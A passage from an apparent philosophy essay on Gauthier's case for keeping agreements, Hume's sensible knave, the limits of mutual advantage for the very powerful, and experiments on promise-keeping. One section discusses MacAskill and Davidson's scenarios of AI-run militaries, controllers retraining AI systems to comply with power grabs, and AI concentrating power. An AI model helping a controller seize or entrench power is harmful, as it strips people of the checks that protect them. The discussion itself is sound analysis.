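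Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed people recordings of a similar television game and asked them how likely each player was to cooperate. On average, viewers rated cooperators only seven percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors.

### Measured accuracy and the formula

Frank's payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0 are three times the formula's 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. We can therefore use his results directly in the condition if we treat his cooperators as constrained maximizers and his defectors as straightforward maximizers.

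The accuracy figures imply that students trusted about 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors. That makes the ratio of *p* to *q* about 1.5, but the formula requires 2.36 when 74% of people cooperate. A constrained maximizer who read people as well as these students did would expect to earn $1.50 from each game, while a cheat trusted as often as the actual defectors were would expect $1.88.

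The combined results are further from what Gauthier needs. With an odds ratio of 2.19, people who trusted 89% of cooperators would also trust about 79% of defectors, a ratio of 1.13. To push the ratio above 2, the least the formula ever requires with these payoffs, they would have to trust fewer than one cooperator in six. The television viewers' ratio would also be too low, at 1.16, if they gave cooperators a 50% chance and defectors 43%.

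Gauthier has two reasonable answers. One is that the required ratio depends on the payoffs, and some agreements require a much lower ratio than Frank's game. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual non-cooperation only 0.1, cheating adds little to the payoff from cooperating, while failing to cooperate loses most of it. With 74% of people constrained, *p*/*q* has to exceed only about 1.17. Frank's students would easily exceed that, although the combined average of 1.13 would still fall slightly short.

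His other answer is that people usually make important agreements with those they know. The evidence that acquaintances predict each other better is thin. In Brosig's experiment, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, while guessing would have been right 74.5% of the time. People who know each other also usually expect to meet again, which gives even a straightforward maximizer a reason to keep an agreement.

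The students probably weren't detecting the disposition Gauthier describes, either. His constrained maximizer has no feelings for her partner and cooperates because being that sort of person benefits her. If Frank is right about sympathy and guilt, people's faces show that they care about others, so an egoist who adopted constraint as a policy might have trouble convincing anyone that she would cooperate.

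Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study a different kind of visibility, in which other players may notice that someone has switched strategies and may change their own in response. Suppose two people mean to cooperate, and one considers cheating. If there is a chance *t* that the other will notice and withdraw, cheating brings 1/3 with chance *t* and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is less than the 2/3 from cooperating whenever *t* is above one-half, so a straightforward maximizer would then cooperate without changing his disposition. But this doesn't answer the Fool, whose partner has already performed and can no longer withdraw.

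### Whether anyone could choose the disposition

Even if the numbers favored constraint, a rational person would have to be able to adopt it. Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as given. Franssen argues that this fits a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, not two rational actors facing each other. An example is two people who each choose a disposition before they meet, when *p* is 80% and *q* is 20%.

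| Payoff to the person choosing | Other chooses constraint | Other chooses straightforward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Straightforward maximization | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Each person does best by choosing the same disposition as the other. Constraint is the better choice only for someone who thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing it. Two rational people could both become constrained or both stay as they were, and they can't tell from rationality alone which to expect. Roh (2005) likewise concludes in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?* that rational agents would not necessarily choose constraint.

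Joseph Heath, in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996), adds that everyone must be good at reading others and must also know how good everyone else is at it, know that the others know this, and so on. He also complains that Gauthier never specifies how anyone acquires the disposition. Koons (1994), by contrast, thinks a person can choose to become a constrained maximizer, and that she could get roughly the same effect by coming to hate intentionally breaking her constraints more than anything else.

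That suggestion leads to a dilemma for Gauthier's book, which MacIntosh (1989) describes in *Two Gauthiers?*. If constraint is a mechanism, like a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, it can make someone cooperate when she would rather cheat. But then she isn't acting freely, and it is hard to see why her act counts as rational. If constraint is a new preference for cooperating with people of the same kind, she acts freely and rationally, but she is doing what she most wants, so nothing is constraining her. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should accept the second account and give up the claim that morality restrains people. Koons's proposal is close to this position.

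McClennen had already moved in this direction. On his account of the same cases, a rational agent never acts against her preferences among the acts open to her, so he thinks calling her constrained may be misleading. Her preferences among acts don't match her preferences among outcomes considered apart from how she reached them.

The mechanism account also has to explain why constraint lasts, since a person who adopted it for gain would want to drop it once her partner had done his share, like the farmer whose crops are already in. MacIntosh concedes that it may be rational to want a disposition one can't drop, because others won't trust one that can be dropped, but he sides with Parfit about the later act. Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) traces the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier to where each thinks a theory of rationality should start. Gauthier starts from an account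 of a fully rational person and counts an act as rational if such a person would choose it, while Parfit starts from an aim and judges dispositions and acts separately by how well each serves it.

Heath proposes to do without the new disposition. In his model, people deal with one another repeatedly, and if anyone defects, everyone stops cooperating. Ordinary maximizers then keep their agreements because they would lose future cooperation by cheating. He also argues that Gauthier was wrong to think outside constraints must be expensive, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Heath's solution is well understood and requires people to know only how others have behaved, not what they are thinking. But it is a form of enforcement, and it gives people no reason to be honest with those they will never deal with again.

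### What Gauthier gave up

Gauthier stopped defending the 1986 theory in the early 1990s. In the 1994 essay with the two farmers, he replaced the choice of a disposition with a test for each commitment, or for a policy of making such commitments. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), he abandoned constrained maximization itself. He no longer believed that rational agents start out as maximizers and then find reasons to constrain themselves.

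According to a review of his selected essays, *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gauthier came to consider the orthodox maximizing theory mistaken and wanted to replace it with one "based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation". An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not Pareto-optimal, because both players could have done better. On Gauthier's later view, a person who defects against a partner willing to cooperate has reasoned badly from the beginning, and no special disposition is needed to correct her.

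The change removes MacIntosh's dilemma, since a rational person no longer has to restrain an impulse that comes from her own rationality. It also relies heavily on a principle of fairness to rule out successful cheating. Pareto-optimality rules out mutual defection, but an outcome in which one party cheats the other is still Pareto-optimal, because the victim could do better only if the cheat did worse.

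The new theory is also a much weaker answer to the Fool. In 1986 Gauthier had accepted the Fool's own standard, that being rational means getting as much as possible of what he wants, and had tried to show that keeping covenants meets it. If rationality includes fair cooperation by definition, the Fool can ask why he should care about being rational in that sense. Anyone who accepts the new standard also still has to work out whether the other person accepts it, and can judge this no better than Frank's students could.

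## Why mutual advantage does not restrain the strongest party

Gauthier argued in 1986 that people have a reason to keep agreements because others will then deal with them. In his examples, each side loses something if the other walks away, but someone much stronger than everyone else may lose nothing.

Suppose Irene, a landowner whom no court can reach, can take 10 from a valley without anyone's help. Paul has a small field there. If he works for her willingly, her harvest is worth 13 more, but he won't do it for less than 3. If they split the remaining 10 evenly, she pays him 8 after the harvest and gains 5. She ends up with 15 if she pays him and 23 if she doesn't. If Paul can see her character perfectly, he will work for her only if she is someone who will pay, so being honest is worth 5 to her.

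Then machines take over more and more of what Paul does, and his work adds less. If he can judge Irene's character only imperfectly, she is still better off being honest as long as honesty makes him sufficiently more willing to work for her. The last column shows how much more likely he must be to work for Irene if she is honest than if she is dishonest, calculated as what his work adds divided by her gain from it.

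| His work adds | She pays him | Her gain if she pays | Times likelier he must be to work for an honest Irene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | no number is enough |

In the last row, Paul could see her character perfectly and be certain that she would keep her word, but his trust would still be worth nothing to her. If other work becomes scarce too, he may accept less than 3, which would preserve some gain for a while, but he can't accept less than he needs to live on.

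Her restraint may end before the gain from Paul's work reaches zero. If seizing his field would bring her 1 but make him stop working for her, she leaves it alone while his work brings her 5 and takes it once his work brings her only 0.5. She also has some control over when that happens, since she may buy the machines partly to stop depending on him.

### The ring and the weaker creatures

The idea that justice is a bargain among people who can't get away with injustice is much older than Hobbes. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says that people would most like to do wrong without punishment, and would least like to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate. Those who can't do wrong unpunished agree on laws that forbid wrongdoing and so protect them from it. He adds that anyone strong enough to resist such an agreement would be mad to accept it.

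Glaucon then tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon says, they would end up behaving in the same way. (Plato did not share this view, and spends much of the book answering it.)

Gauthier has a partial answer to the case of Gyges, whose ring hides what he does. Gyges still needed the other shepherds to choose him as a messenger, and they might have noticed what sort of man he was. But Glaucon's remark about the man who can resist doesn't depend on a ring. Such a man could do wrong openly, even if others knew his character.

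Hume considered strength without concealment in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined creatures living among us who were rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property against our will. *Hume on Resentment* notes that because these creatures are rational, they can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior position. They lack only the power to make anyone regret mistreating them.

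Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to think of Native Americans in this way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity toward them. Sugden (2019) observes in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that it is hard to know how Hume would have shown that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane. He could have said that they were mistaken because the people they mistreated were far from helpless, but that argument would fail wherever the weaker side really was helpless.

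Sugden's reconstruction of Hume's earlier theory, in the *Treatise of Human Nature*, helps to explain why justice stops there. A rule of property is a convention if it meets four conditions:

1. Everyone keeps the rule.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep it.
3. Each person prefers to keep it as long as the others do.
4. Everyone prefers a world where people keep it to one with no rule at all.

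Irene fails the fourth condition once Paul's work brings her 0.5 and his field is worth 1. She gets 10.5 if they respect each other's property and 11 if no rule requires them to.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf objects that a theory is not a proper account of justice if it denies all the benefits of justice to people who can't contribute. Sugden replies that Hume was explaining where moral feelings come from, and that in Hume's view duties of humanity could be as strict as duties of justice. For example, a father's duty to look after his children is no weaker than a debtor's duty to pay. This is a good defense of Hume, but it relies on sympathy, which Gauthier deliberately left out of his argument.

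### Gauthier's own limit

Gauthier accepted the consequence in *Morals by Agreement*, writing that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He also imagined a population of purple and green people. If the purple people have nothing to gain from the green people, or can get what they want from them without giving anything back, his theory places no moral limits on how the purple people treat the green people.

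The book includes a rule that Gauthier called the Lockean proviso, after John Locke, which forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else's worse. It applies even before they bargain, so Irene couldn't seize Paul's field first and then negotiate. Gauthier justified the proviso by arguing that a bargain based on earlier coercion would be unstable. That gives people a reason to respect it only if they expect to gain from cooperating, so it doesn't protect Paul if Irene has good machines and expects to gain nothing from working with him.

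### Barry's two objections

The British philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that mutual advantage is a poor basis for justice even when both sides gain. Pelligra's *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail* retells Barry's example of two neighbors, one who wants quiet and one who likes loud music. If the noisy neighbor can endure a feud better, the other will eventually give way. Both may prefer the resulting deal to a daily feud, but its terms depend on who could hold out longer.

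The same thing can happen between Irene and Paul. If she first drives away the other farmers who might have hired him, he may be willing to work for 1 instead of 3. They then have 12 to share, and an even split gives her 6 and him a wage of 7, which is 1 less than before. She has gained by making his alternatives worse, although they still split the 12 evenly. The proviso is meant to rule this out, but the reason for respecting it weakens as she needs him less.

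Barry's other objection is about whether people will keep the agreement. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross 2001) explains that Barry asks three questions of any theory of justice: what makes its rules just, what motivates people to follow them, and how the two answers fit together. If the motive is self-interest, everyone has the Fool's reason to break the agreement once they have made it. Gauthier replied, much as Hobbes had, that people do better if others can trust them. Cross thinks it is an open question whether enough people would accept this to keep an agreement stable. Even if they did, the reply fails for the strongest party, because it assumes that the trust of others is worth having.

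According to *Someone Else's Shoes* in the London Review of Books, Barry concluded that a theory that starts from people's existing advantages will reproduce them, because the weak settle for less for fear that the strong will refuse to bargain at all. Such a theory can produce justice only if it assumes justice at the start. Barry did this in his own theory by assuming that people want rules that nobody could reasonably reject. He didn't claim that this would restrain someone who lacked that wish. Cross quotes him as calling it "an absurd demand" that a theory of justice should force people to behave justly whatever their inclinations.

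### What the strong may still need

Complete and permanent power is rare, which gives even the strong some reason for caution. Hobbes thought the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. If Irene has a 10% chance of losing power one day, and the people she has robbed would then take 20 from her, she gains only 1 by seizing Paul's field but loses 2 on average, so she should leave it alone. This is an argument from advantage, and it weakens as her position becomes more secure. At a 2% chance, her expected loss is only 0.4, so she should take the field.

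The same risk also gives her a reason to secure her power. A wall that removed the danger would be worth 1 to her, since she could then take the field. With a hundred fields like Paul's, the same wall would be worth 100. The fear of losing power can therefore lead a ruler to entrench herself instead of treating people better.

A ruler also needs willing cooperation, because unwilling subordinates can work slowly, hide what they know or refuse orders at a critical moment. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of the attempted Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters ordered a special forces unit, the Alpha Group, to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

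This too is an argument from advantage, since it depends on the gain from other people's cooperation being larger than it looks. It can be a good argument, but it gives the strongest party a reason for restraint only toward people whose cooperation matters to it. A ruler who needs an army can pay the soldiers well and let them take everyone else's land.

A promise made while the stronger party still gains from cooperating might protect more people. Suppose Irene needs Paul's help with one last harvest before her machines arrive, and he agrees because she promises never to take his field. On Gauthier's 1994 test, she should keep a commitment if doing so leaves her at least as well off as she would have been had she never made it. Without the promise, she would have had 11, with 10 from the valley and 1 from the field. If she keeps it, she has 15, so she should leave the field alone even though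 she no longer needs Paul.

Under the test, she is no longer bound by the promise if the machines later make his field worth 8 to her, since she would then have had 18 without it. This is a serious weakness because, as people gain power, the possessions they could take from others tend to become more useful to them. The test also does not protect people she never needed to promise anything, and it relies on the premise that Parfit rejected.

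Irene might instead value fair dealing for itself. If treating Paul fairly is worth 2 to her, she will leave alone a field worth 1. This can be counted as a gain, but it isn't an argument from advantage, because it gives no reason to be fair to someone who doesn't already care about fairness. Glaucon proposed testing for such a value by imagining a just man whom everybody takes for a villain until he dies, so that justice brings him neither honors nor rewards. Anyone who stays just in that position must have a motive other than honors or rewards.

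Gauthier hoped that people who benefit from working together would come to care about one another. If so, Irene might go on protecting Paul out of affection after the machines had replaced him. His protection would then depend on her affection rather than on mutual advantage, and that affection might not extend to strangers whose help she had never needed. There is also no guarantee that she would keep it once her power was secure.

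### Needing fewer people

The Alpha Group's refusal mattered because the plotters had to rely on human soldiers. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to run fully automated organizations, potentially including the military. If they are right, a controller (a person or organization that can decide what the most capable AI systems are built and used to do) may no longer need the consent of people like those commanders. It may not need the consent of officials and employees either, if AI can do their work. A controller would still depend on whoever supplied its chips and electricity, at least until AI could supply them too.

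AI systems might refuse to help someone seize power. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a general planning a coup tells the AI building up a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone. One version of the AI complies because nothing in its training forbids it, while another recognizes the plan, refuses and reports him. MacAskill and Davidson concede that a user set on seizing power will usually ignore an AI's objections or tell it to act differently, and that many users will find ways around its character. But they argue that companies have a good deal of freedom to decide how their systems behave in rare crises, because market pressures don't directly shape such behavior.

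Such a refusal could stop a general who has to use an AI that someone else designed. It protects much less against the company that chose the AI's character, or against a government able to dictate that choice. Either could have the AI retrained to comply, whereas the Soviet plotters couldn't quickly retrain the Alpha Group's commanders.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI has to concentrate power. It grants that this could be the "default path", since more capable systems need ever larger data centers that few can afford. But it argues that people, institutions and legislators can still choose to spread access to AI, and it credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than saintly presidents. Even if AI replaced soldiers and officials, the essay denies that one party must control the replacements. If several parties had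 powerful AI, each would still have something to gain from the others and something to fear from them, so Gauthier's argument could still apply among them, though that argument would do little for people who had no such AI and whose work nobody needed.

Resolve would be useful even to a controller who needed nobody. It can help her keep grain stored against a famine when she is tempted to spend it on a feast. But it serves a plan to drive people out of the valley just as well as a plan to protect them. If Irene neither needs nor fears Paul, she has no reason to make his safety part of her plans unless she cares about him or believes that robbing him is wrong. Once she has decided to protect him, resolve can help her keep to that decision when she badly wants his field.

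## Internalized values and how they differ from resolve

Irene might leave Paul's field alone for either of two reasons, and someone watching the field couldn't tell which. She may badly want it, and would take it if she were deciding afresh, but is keeping a resolution she made last year to protect him. Or she may have an internalized value, so that she has no wish to take what belongs to Paul and needs no resolve to leave it alone.

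Suppose Irene discovers that she misremembered and never made any decision about Paul. If only the supposed decision was holding her back, she can now take the field, but if she cares about what belongs to Paul, she still has the same reason not to. Resolve therefore protects only the people Irene has planned to protect, whereas a value can cover a stranger who moved into the valley this morning. Resolve and values also fail in different ways. Resolve can give way when she reconsiders or gets tired of resisting. A value can be outweighed by a larger consideration, or she may stop holding it, and having power may contribute to that change.

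An agent with internalized values poses no problem for sophisticated choice. Suppose Paul will work for Irene only if she promises not to seize his field after the harvest. Seizing the field would gain her 8, but her guilt at breaking the promise would take away 10, so she won't do it. Paul can work this out from her preferences, by the same backward induction that predicted Mara would play her game. Irene can work it out too, so she can promise sincerely. This explanation doesn't require giving up separability or claiming that a useful intention makes the later act rational. Although her guilt concerns an earlier promise, the broken promise can count as part of the outcome, like the risk that Ruth had already run. On one of the two readings of McClennen's resolute chooser, resolve is also a preference, though not a preference for treating Paul well.

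Guilt alone doesn't make a value Irene's own. Suppose a doctor offers her a pill that would remove all her qualms about Paul. If she would gladly take it, she regards her conscience as a nuisance, like a fear of heights, and Paul would lose his field once she took the pill. If the value is hers, she will refuse, because she can foresee what she would do to Paul without those qualms.

### What happens as the stakes rise

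A value can be one weight among others. Irene's guilt of 10 stops a betrayal worth 8 but not one worth 80, so her loyalty depends heavily on which temptations she meets. If each year brings a 5% chance of gaining 80 by betraying Paul, she has only about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power 20) of going twenty years without such an opportunity. Even if she keeps a hundred small promises in the meantime, Paul will learn very little from them about what she would do for 80. Her guilt may grow with the harm done, but that helps Paul only if it grows as fast as her gain. New machines can make his field ten times as useful to Irene without making its loss ten times as bad for him.

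A value can also be a constraint, which no gain outweighs. Irene then stays honest knowing what she gives up, whether that is 8 or 80. Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). They restrict how people may pursue their goals, rather than being another goal to weigh against the rest. Nozick left open whether they may be violated to avoid a moral catastrophe. If they may, a constraint is really a value with a very large weight, and someone who persuades herself that a catastrophe is coming can set it aside.

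Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that constraints are also awkward to apply under risk. If no gain could justify even the smallest chance of breaking a promise, Irene could hardly promise to deliver grain on Friday, since any cart may lose a wheel. If she accepts a 1% chance, she needs a reason for refusing 2%. A larger prize also gives her a stronger motive to find a reading of her promise that lets her have it. She promised not to take the field, for example, but she could decide that the promise doesn't cover the stream that waters it.

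A person may also find some acts unthinkable. Harry Frankfurt's essay "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) discusses Martin Luther's reported declaration that he could do no other. Luther had the physical power to back down and could see reasons to, but he couldn't bring himself to do it. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. It differs from addiction because an addict may hate the craving he can't resist, while someone under volitional necessity cares too much about something to act against it and doesn't want to be able to. In a later essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, decides to do it, and finds when the moment comes that she can't.

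Bernard Williams made a related point in "Moral Incapacity" (1993). A man who can't lift a rock will fail if he tries, whereas a man who is morally incapable of betraying a friend might well succeed but won't try. He concludes "I can't" by thinking about what to do, so his conclusion expresses his character rather than an obstacle to the act. Twenty years earlier, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", Williams had observed that some people think it dishonorable even to consider doing certain things.

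An unthinkable act is a branch of the decision tree that the agent never considers, so she needs no device like Mara's lockbox to rule it out. Raising the offer from 8 to 80 to 8,000 makes no difference because she isn't comparing it with anything, and a huge offer might only make her wary. It is hard to know who is like this. The mother in Frankfurt's example learned what she couldn't do only when she tried to do it, and people who sincerely say they could never betray a friend may be just as wrong. An act can also become thinkable by small steps. A landowner who would never seize a field might move the fence by a yard every spring. People can also find good acts unthinkable, as a proud man may with apologizing.

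### Sen and Frank on motives that cost something

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen divided concern for others into sympathy and commitment. If you try to stop someone being tortured because the thought of it makes you sick, you act from sympathy. If the thought doesn't make you feel worse off, but you try to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. A committed person can choose an act that she expects to leave her worse off than an alternative would.

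Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. Sen's answer is that this is right if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, but if he would have taken it out of commitment, he still wanted the large one.

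That boy somewhat resembles a resolute chooser because he would have acted against something he wanted, but he would have done it for a principle rather than because of an earlier plan. In a 1985 essay, Sen went further and held that committed people may act on something other than their own goals. Philip Pettit objected in 2005 that it is hard to make sense of someone acting intentionally without serving any goal of her own. If Pettit is right, Sen's commitment is an internalized value that requires its holder to give something up. Paul could then predict what Irene will do from her goals, though he would go wrong if he considered only what would benefit her.

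Sen also suggested that people can rank sets of preferences as well as outcomes. Two people who would each rather keep an agreement, provided that the other does, can get 3 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two selfish people would get 1 each. Two selfish people therefore each have a selfish reason to wish that they both had these cooperative preferences. People can't acquire such preferences just by wishing for them, but Robert Frank thought that evolution had produced them.

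In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank describes Jones, who owns a $200 briefcase that Smith covets. If Smith steals it, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in pay to get it back. A calculating Jones would let the matter drop, so Smith steals the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be furious enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps the briefcase without losing any pay. Guilt can work in a similar way. A person who would feel too guilty to cheat is a better partner, provided that others can tell, and Gauthier's argument had difficulty with that same condition.

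Guilt also deters cheating because people feel it when they choose. The gain from cheating is usually immediate and the damage to a reputation comes later, so an impatient person may cheat even when it is against his own interests. Suppose he gains 5 now by cheating and loses 8 next year, and he counts later losses at half. He compares 5 with 4 and cheats. If he also feels guilt worth 2 when he chooses, he compares 3 with 4 and stays honest.

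Frank's theory explains why a conscience might benefit the person who has it, but that benefit would be a poor motive for having one. If Irene valued her conscience only because it attracted partners, she would ask the doctor for the pill as soon as she no longer needed partners.

### The sensible knave

Hume described a man without such feelings, the sensible knave, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. The knave shares the Fool's opinions but keeps them to himself. He agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

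Hume gave the knave two answers. One was that knaves tend to overreach. They mean to cheat in moderation, but eventually give in to a larger temptation and lose their reputations for good. If a typical fraud gains the knave 1 and being caught loses him 50, he should cheat only when the chance of being caught is below 2%, and people judge such small chances badly. This is sound advice, but it gives him a reason to be more careful rather than more honest.

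Hume's other reply was that honest people enjoy peace of mind and satisfaction with their past conduct, while knaves give these up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Peace of mind is a reward only for people who would be troubled by having cheated, and Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that would convince a real knave.

Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who acts for reasons must value his own humanity, and that he must then value everyone else's, because reasons cannot be private. A knave can accept the first step and reject the second, saying that his humanity gives him reasons and Paul's gives Paul reasons. Philosophers still disagree about whether he can stop there. Even if he can't, he would also have to care more about being consistent than about having the field. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only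 if he could reach it by sound deliberation from motives he already has. On that view, the knave may have no motive that an argument could appeal to.

Aristotle reached a similar conclusion about upbringing at the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought that arguments don't make most people decent, and that habit must first prepare the listener, as a farmer prepares the soil for seed. That seems right about the knave but is too pessimistic about everyone else, because an argument can show someone who already hates theft that moving a fence is theft.

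### Promises that nobody enforces

Economists have tried to measure how many people behave like knaves when it is safe. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could stay out of the game, which gave each of them $5, or trust player B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B got $10 and A got $12, unless the die came up 1, in which case A got nothing. So if A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1. With no communication, 44% of Bs chose to roll, compared with 67% when B could first send A a written message. Letting A write to B instead had no such effect.

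Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt about disappointing people. If B thinks that A puts the chance of a roll at *τ*, he thinks A expects 10*τ* dollars. Taking the $14 then makes him feel guilt of 10*γτ*, where *γ* is his sensitivity to guilt. He rolls if 14 − 10*γτ* is less than 10, or equivalently if *γτ* is above 0.4. A person whose *γ* is 0.6 will roll if he thinks A's confidence is above two-thirds, so a promise that raises his estimate of it from 50% to 80% would change his choice. The students' guesses fit the model. When Bs could send messages, those who rolled put A's confidence at 73% on average, and those who didn't put it at 45%.

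Guilt in this model is a weight, and its effect depends on which payoffs rise. If every payoff rises tenfold, so do B's guilt and his gain from cheating, and he makes the same choice. But if only the reward for cheating rises, from $14 to $50, *γτ* has to be above 4 instead of 0.4 to keep him from cheating.

However, the students' guesses may have followed from their choices, since someone who means to roll may assume that others expect it of him. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated promises from expectations. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs before a computer picked one student from each pair to make the same choice about the die. In half of the pairs, the computer then replaced the other student with a stranger from another pair. The student making the choice knew about the switch and could read what the stranger's previous partner had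 promised. The stranger didn't know about the switch, so he expected just as much as before.

Students who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they were paired with the person they had promised. When they were paired with a stranger who had received the same promise from somebody else, they rolled 54% of the time, although they thought the stranger's expectations were about as high. They rolled 52% of the time if nobody had promised the stranger anything. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, not only about what others expect.

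That conclusion didn't hold in a later experiment in Rome, which used the same switch in the 2006 game, where B sends a single message and A can't reply. The three figures were then 74%, 70% and 59%, so expectations mattered and having made the promise oneself added almost nothing. Vanberg's students had usually promised each other the same thing. This is closer to an agreement and may be why they felt bound to a particular person. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) used imagined situations in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* and found that the promise and the expectation each had its own effect.

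Promising may also change nobody, if honest people simply make more promises. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports that people who promised were more trustworthy even when the experimenters never delivered the message. But average cooperation didn't fall when the experimenters allowed only messages without promises. In Charness and Dufwenberg's *Broken Promises* (2008), a ready-made promise that B could choose to send worked hardly better than silence. This matters less for Paul's purposes than it might seem, because if promises only reveal who is honest, those people were already honest before they promised.

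Effects are stronger when people promise to give money back. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered online workers a small bonus, or a larger one if they promised to return part of it later. A control group could take the larger bonus and return whatever they liked. In *Promises on the go*, experimenters gave students at a German cafeteria €4 and counted how many returned at least half.

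| Experiment | Amount to return | Returned it after promising | Returned it without promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woike and Kanngiesser, first study | $0.05 | 94–95% | 33% |
| Second study, low stakes | $0.10 | 98% | 24% |
| Second study, high stakes | $1 | 89% | 11% |
| Third study, no reminder | $0.10 | 73% | 34% |
| *Promises on the go* | €2 | 63% | 22% |

The figures for the second and third studies leave out workers who misunderstood or misremembered the task. When the experimenters asked for the money back without using the word "promise", 74% returned it. Other workers, paid to guess the results of the first study, thought that only 58% of those who wrote out a promise would keep it. Ederer and Schneider found in *Trust and Promises over Time* that communication, mostly through promises, raised trustworthiness by about 50%, even when three weeks passed before the person had to act.

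The promise-keepers might have been worried about what the experimenters thought of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the 2006 game, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. In their third study, Woike and Kanngiesser had half of the workers think of a digit and return nothing if it matched one that the computer then showed them, so anyone could keep the money by pretending to have guessed right. Repayment fell from 58% to 52% across all groups, about what honest reporting would produce, since one worker in ten should have matched the digit.

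### Larger stakes

Most of these people could have gained only a few dollars by cheating. *Predicting Dishonesty When the Stakes Are High* (2022) raised the possible winnings to $530 for 75 adults in California. They met in pairs for two minutes, and nearly all of them promised to cooperate. One person then decided how much of $120 to send to the other, who received a multiple of it and decided how much to return. About 31% broke their promises as senders and 28% as returners. During the conversation, senders who later broke their promises had 38% more of a stress hormone in their blood than those who kept them. Returners, who were more like the farmer whose crops are already in, showed no such difference. Promise-breakers in both roles felt worse afterward.

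The contestants on *Golden Balls* played for still more. They chose to split the jackpot 73% of the time when it was £500 or less and about 45% of the time when it was larger. The rate then stayed roughly level, although the largest jackpot was over £100,000. Cooperation would have collapsed at some point if every contestant had given honesty about the same weight, and it would not have fallen at all if honesty had been a constraint for everyone. The pattern fits a mixed population, in which some people will steal for a few thousand pounds and others won't for any sum on offer. It could also be that the show made small jackpots look trivial, so contestants playing for them preferred to seem nice on television.

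Even contestants who steal may not like to lie outright. *Malleable Lies*, a study of a high-stakes game show of the same type, found that contestants were less likely to cooperate if their statements were conditional or left something implicit. Someone planning to steal apparently prefers a statement he can later defend as true. A rule against lying that allows such statements would do little to protect his victim.

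No experimenter can offer people a kingdom, so nobody knows where the curve goes after £100,000.

### Penalties and inner motives

Adding a penalty can backfire even when many people keep promises without enforcement. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the effect of a fine at ten day-care centers in Haifa in "A Fine Is a Price" (2000). After four weeks of observation, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who collected their children at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centers roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine several weeks later.

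Economists call this crowding out. The parents had apparently felt it was inconsiderate to keep a teacher waiting, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy. Removing the fine didn't bring the old feeling back. A much larger fine would presumably have made them punctual, so a small penalty may be worse than either a large one or none, and most fines are small for someone as rich as Irene.

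A threat can also offend people who meant to behave well. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003), one person invested money with another and could threaten a fine if the other returned too little. Recipients returned the least when the investor threatened a fine and the most when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to, which they seem to have taken as a sign of trust.

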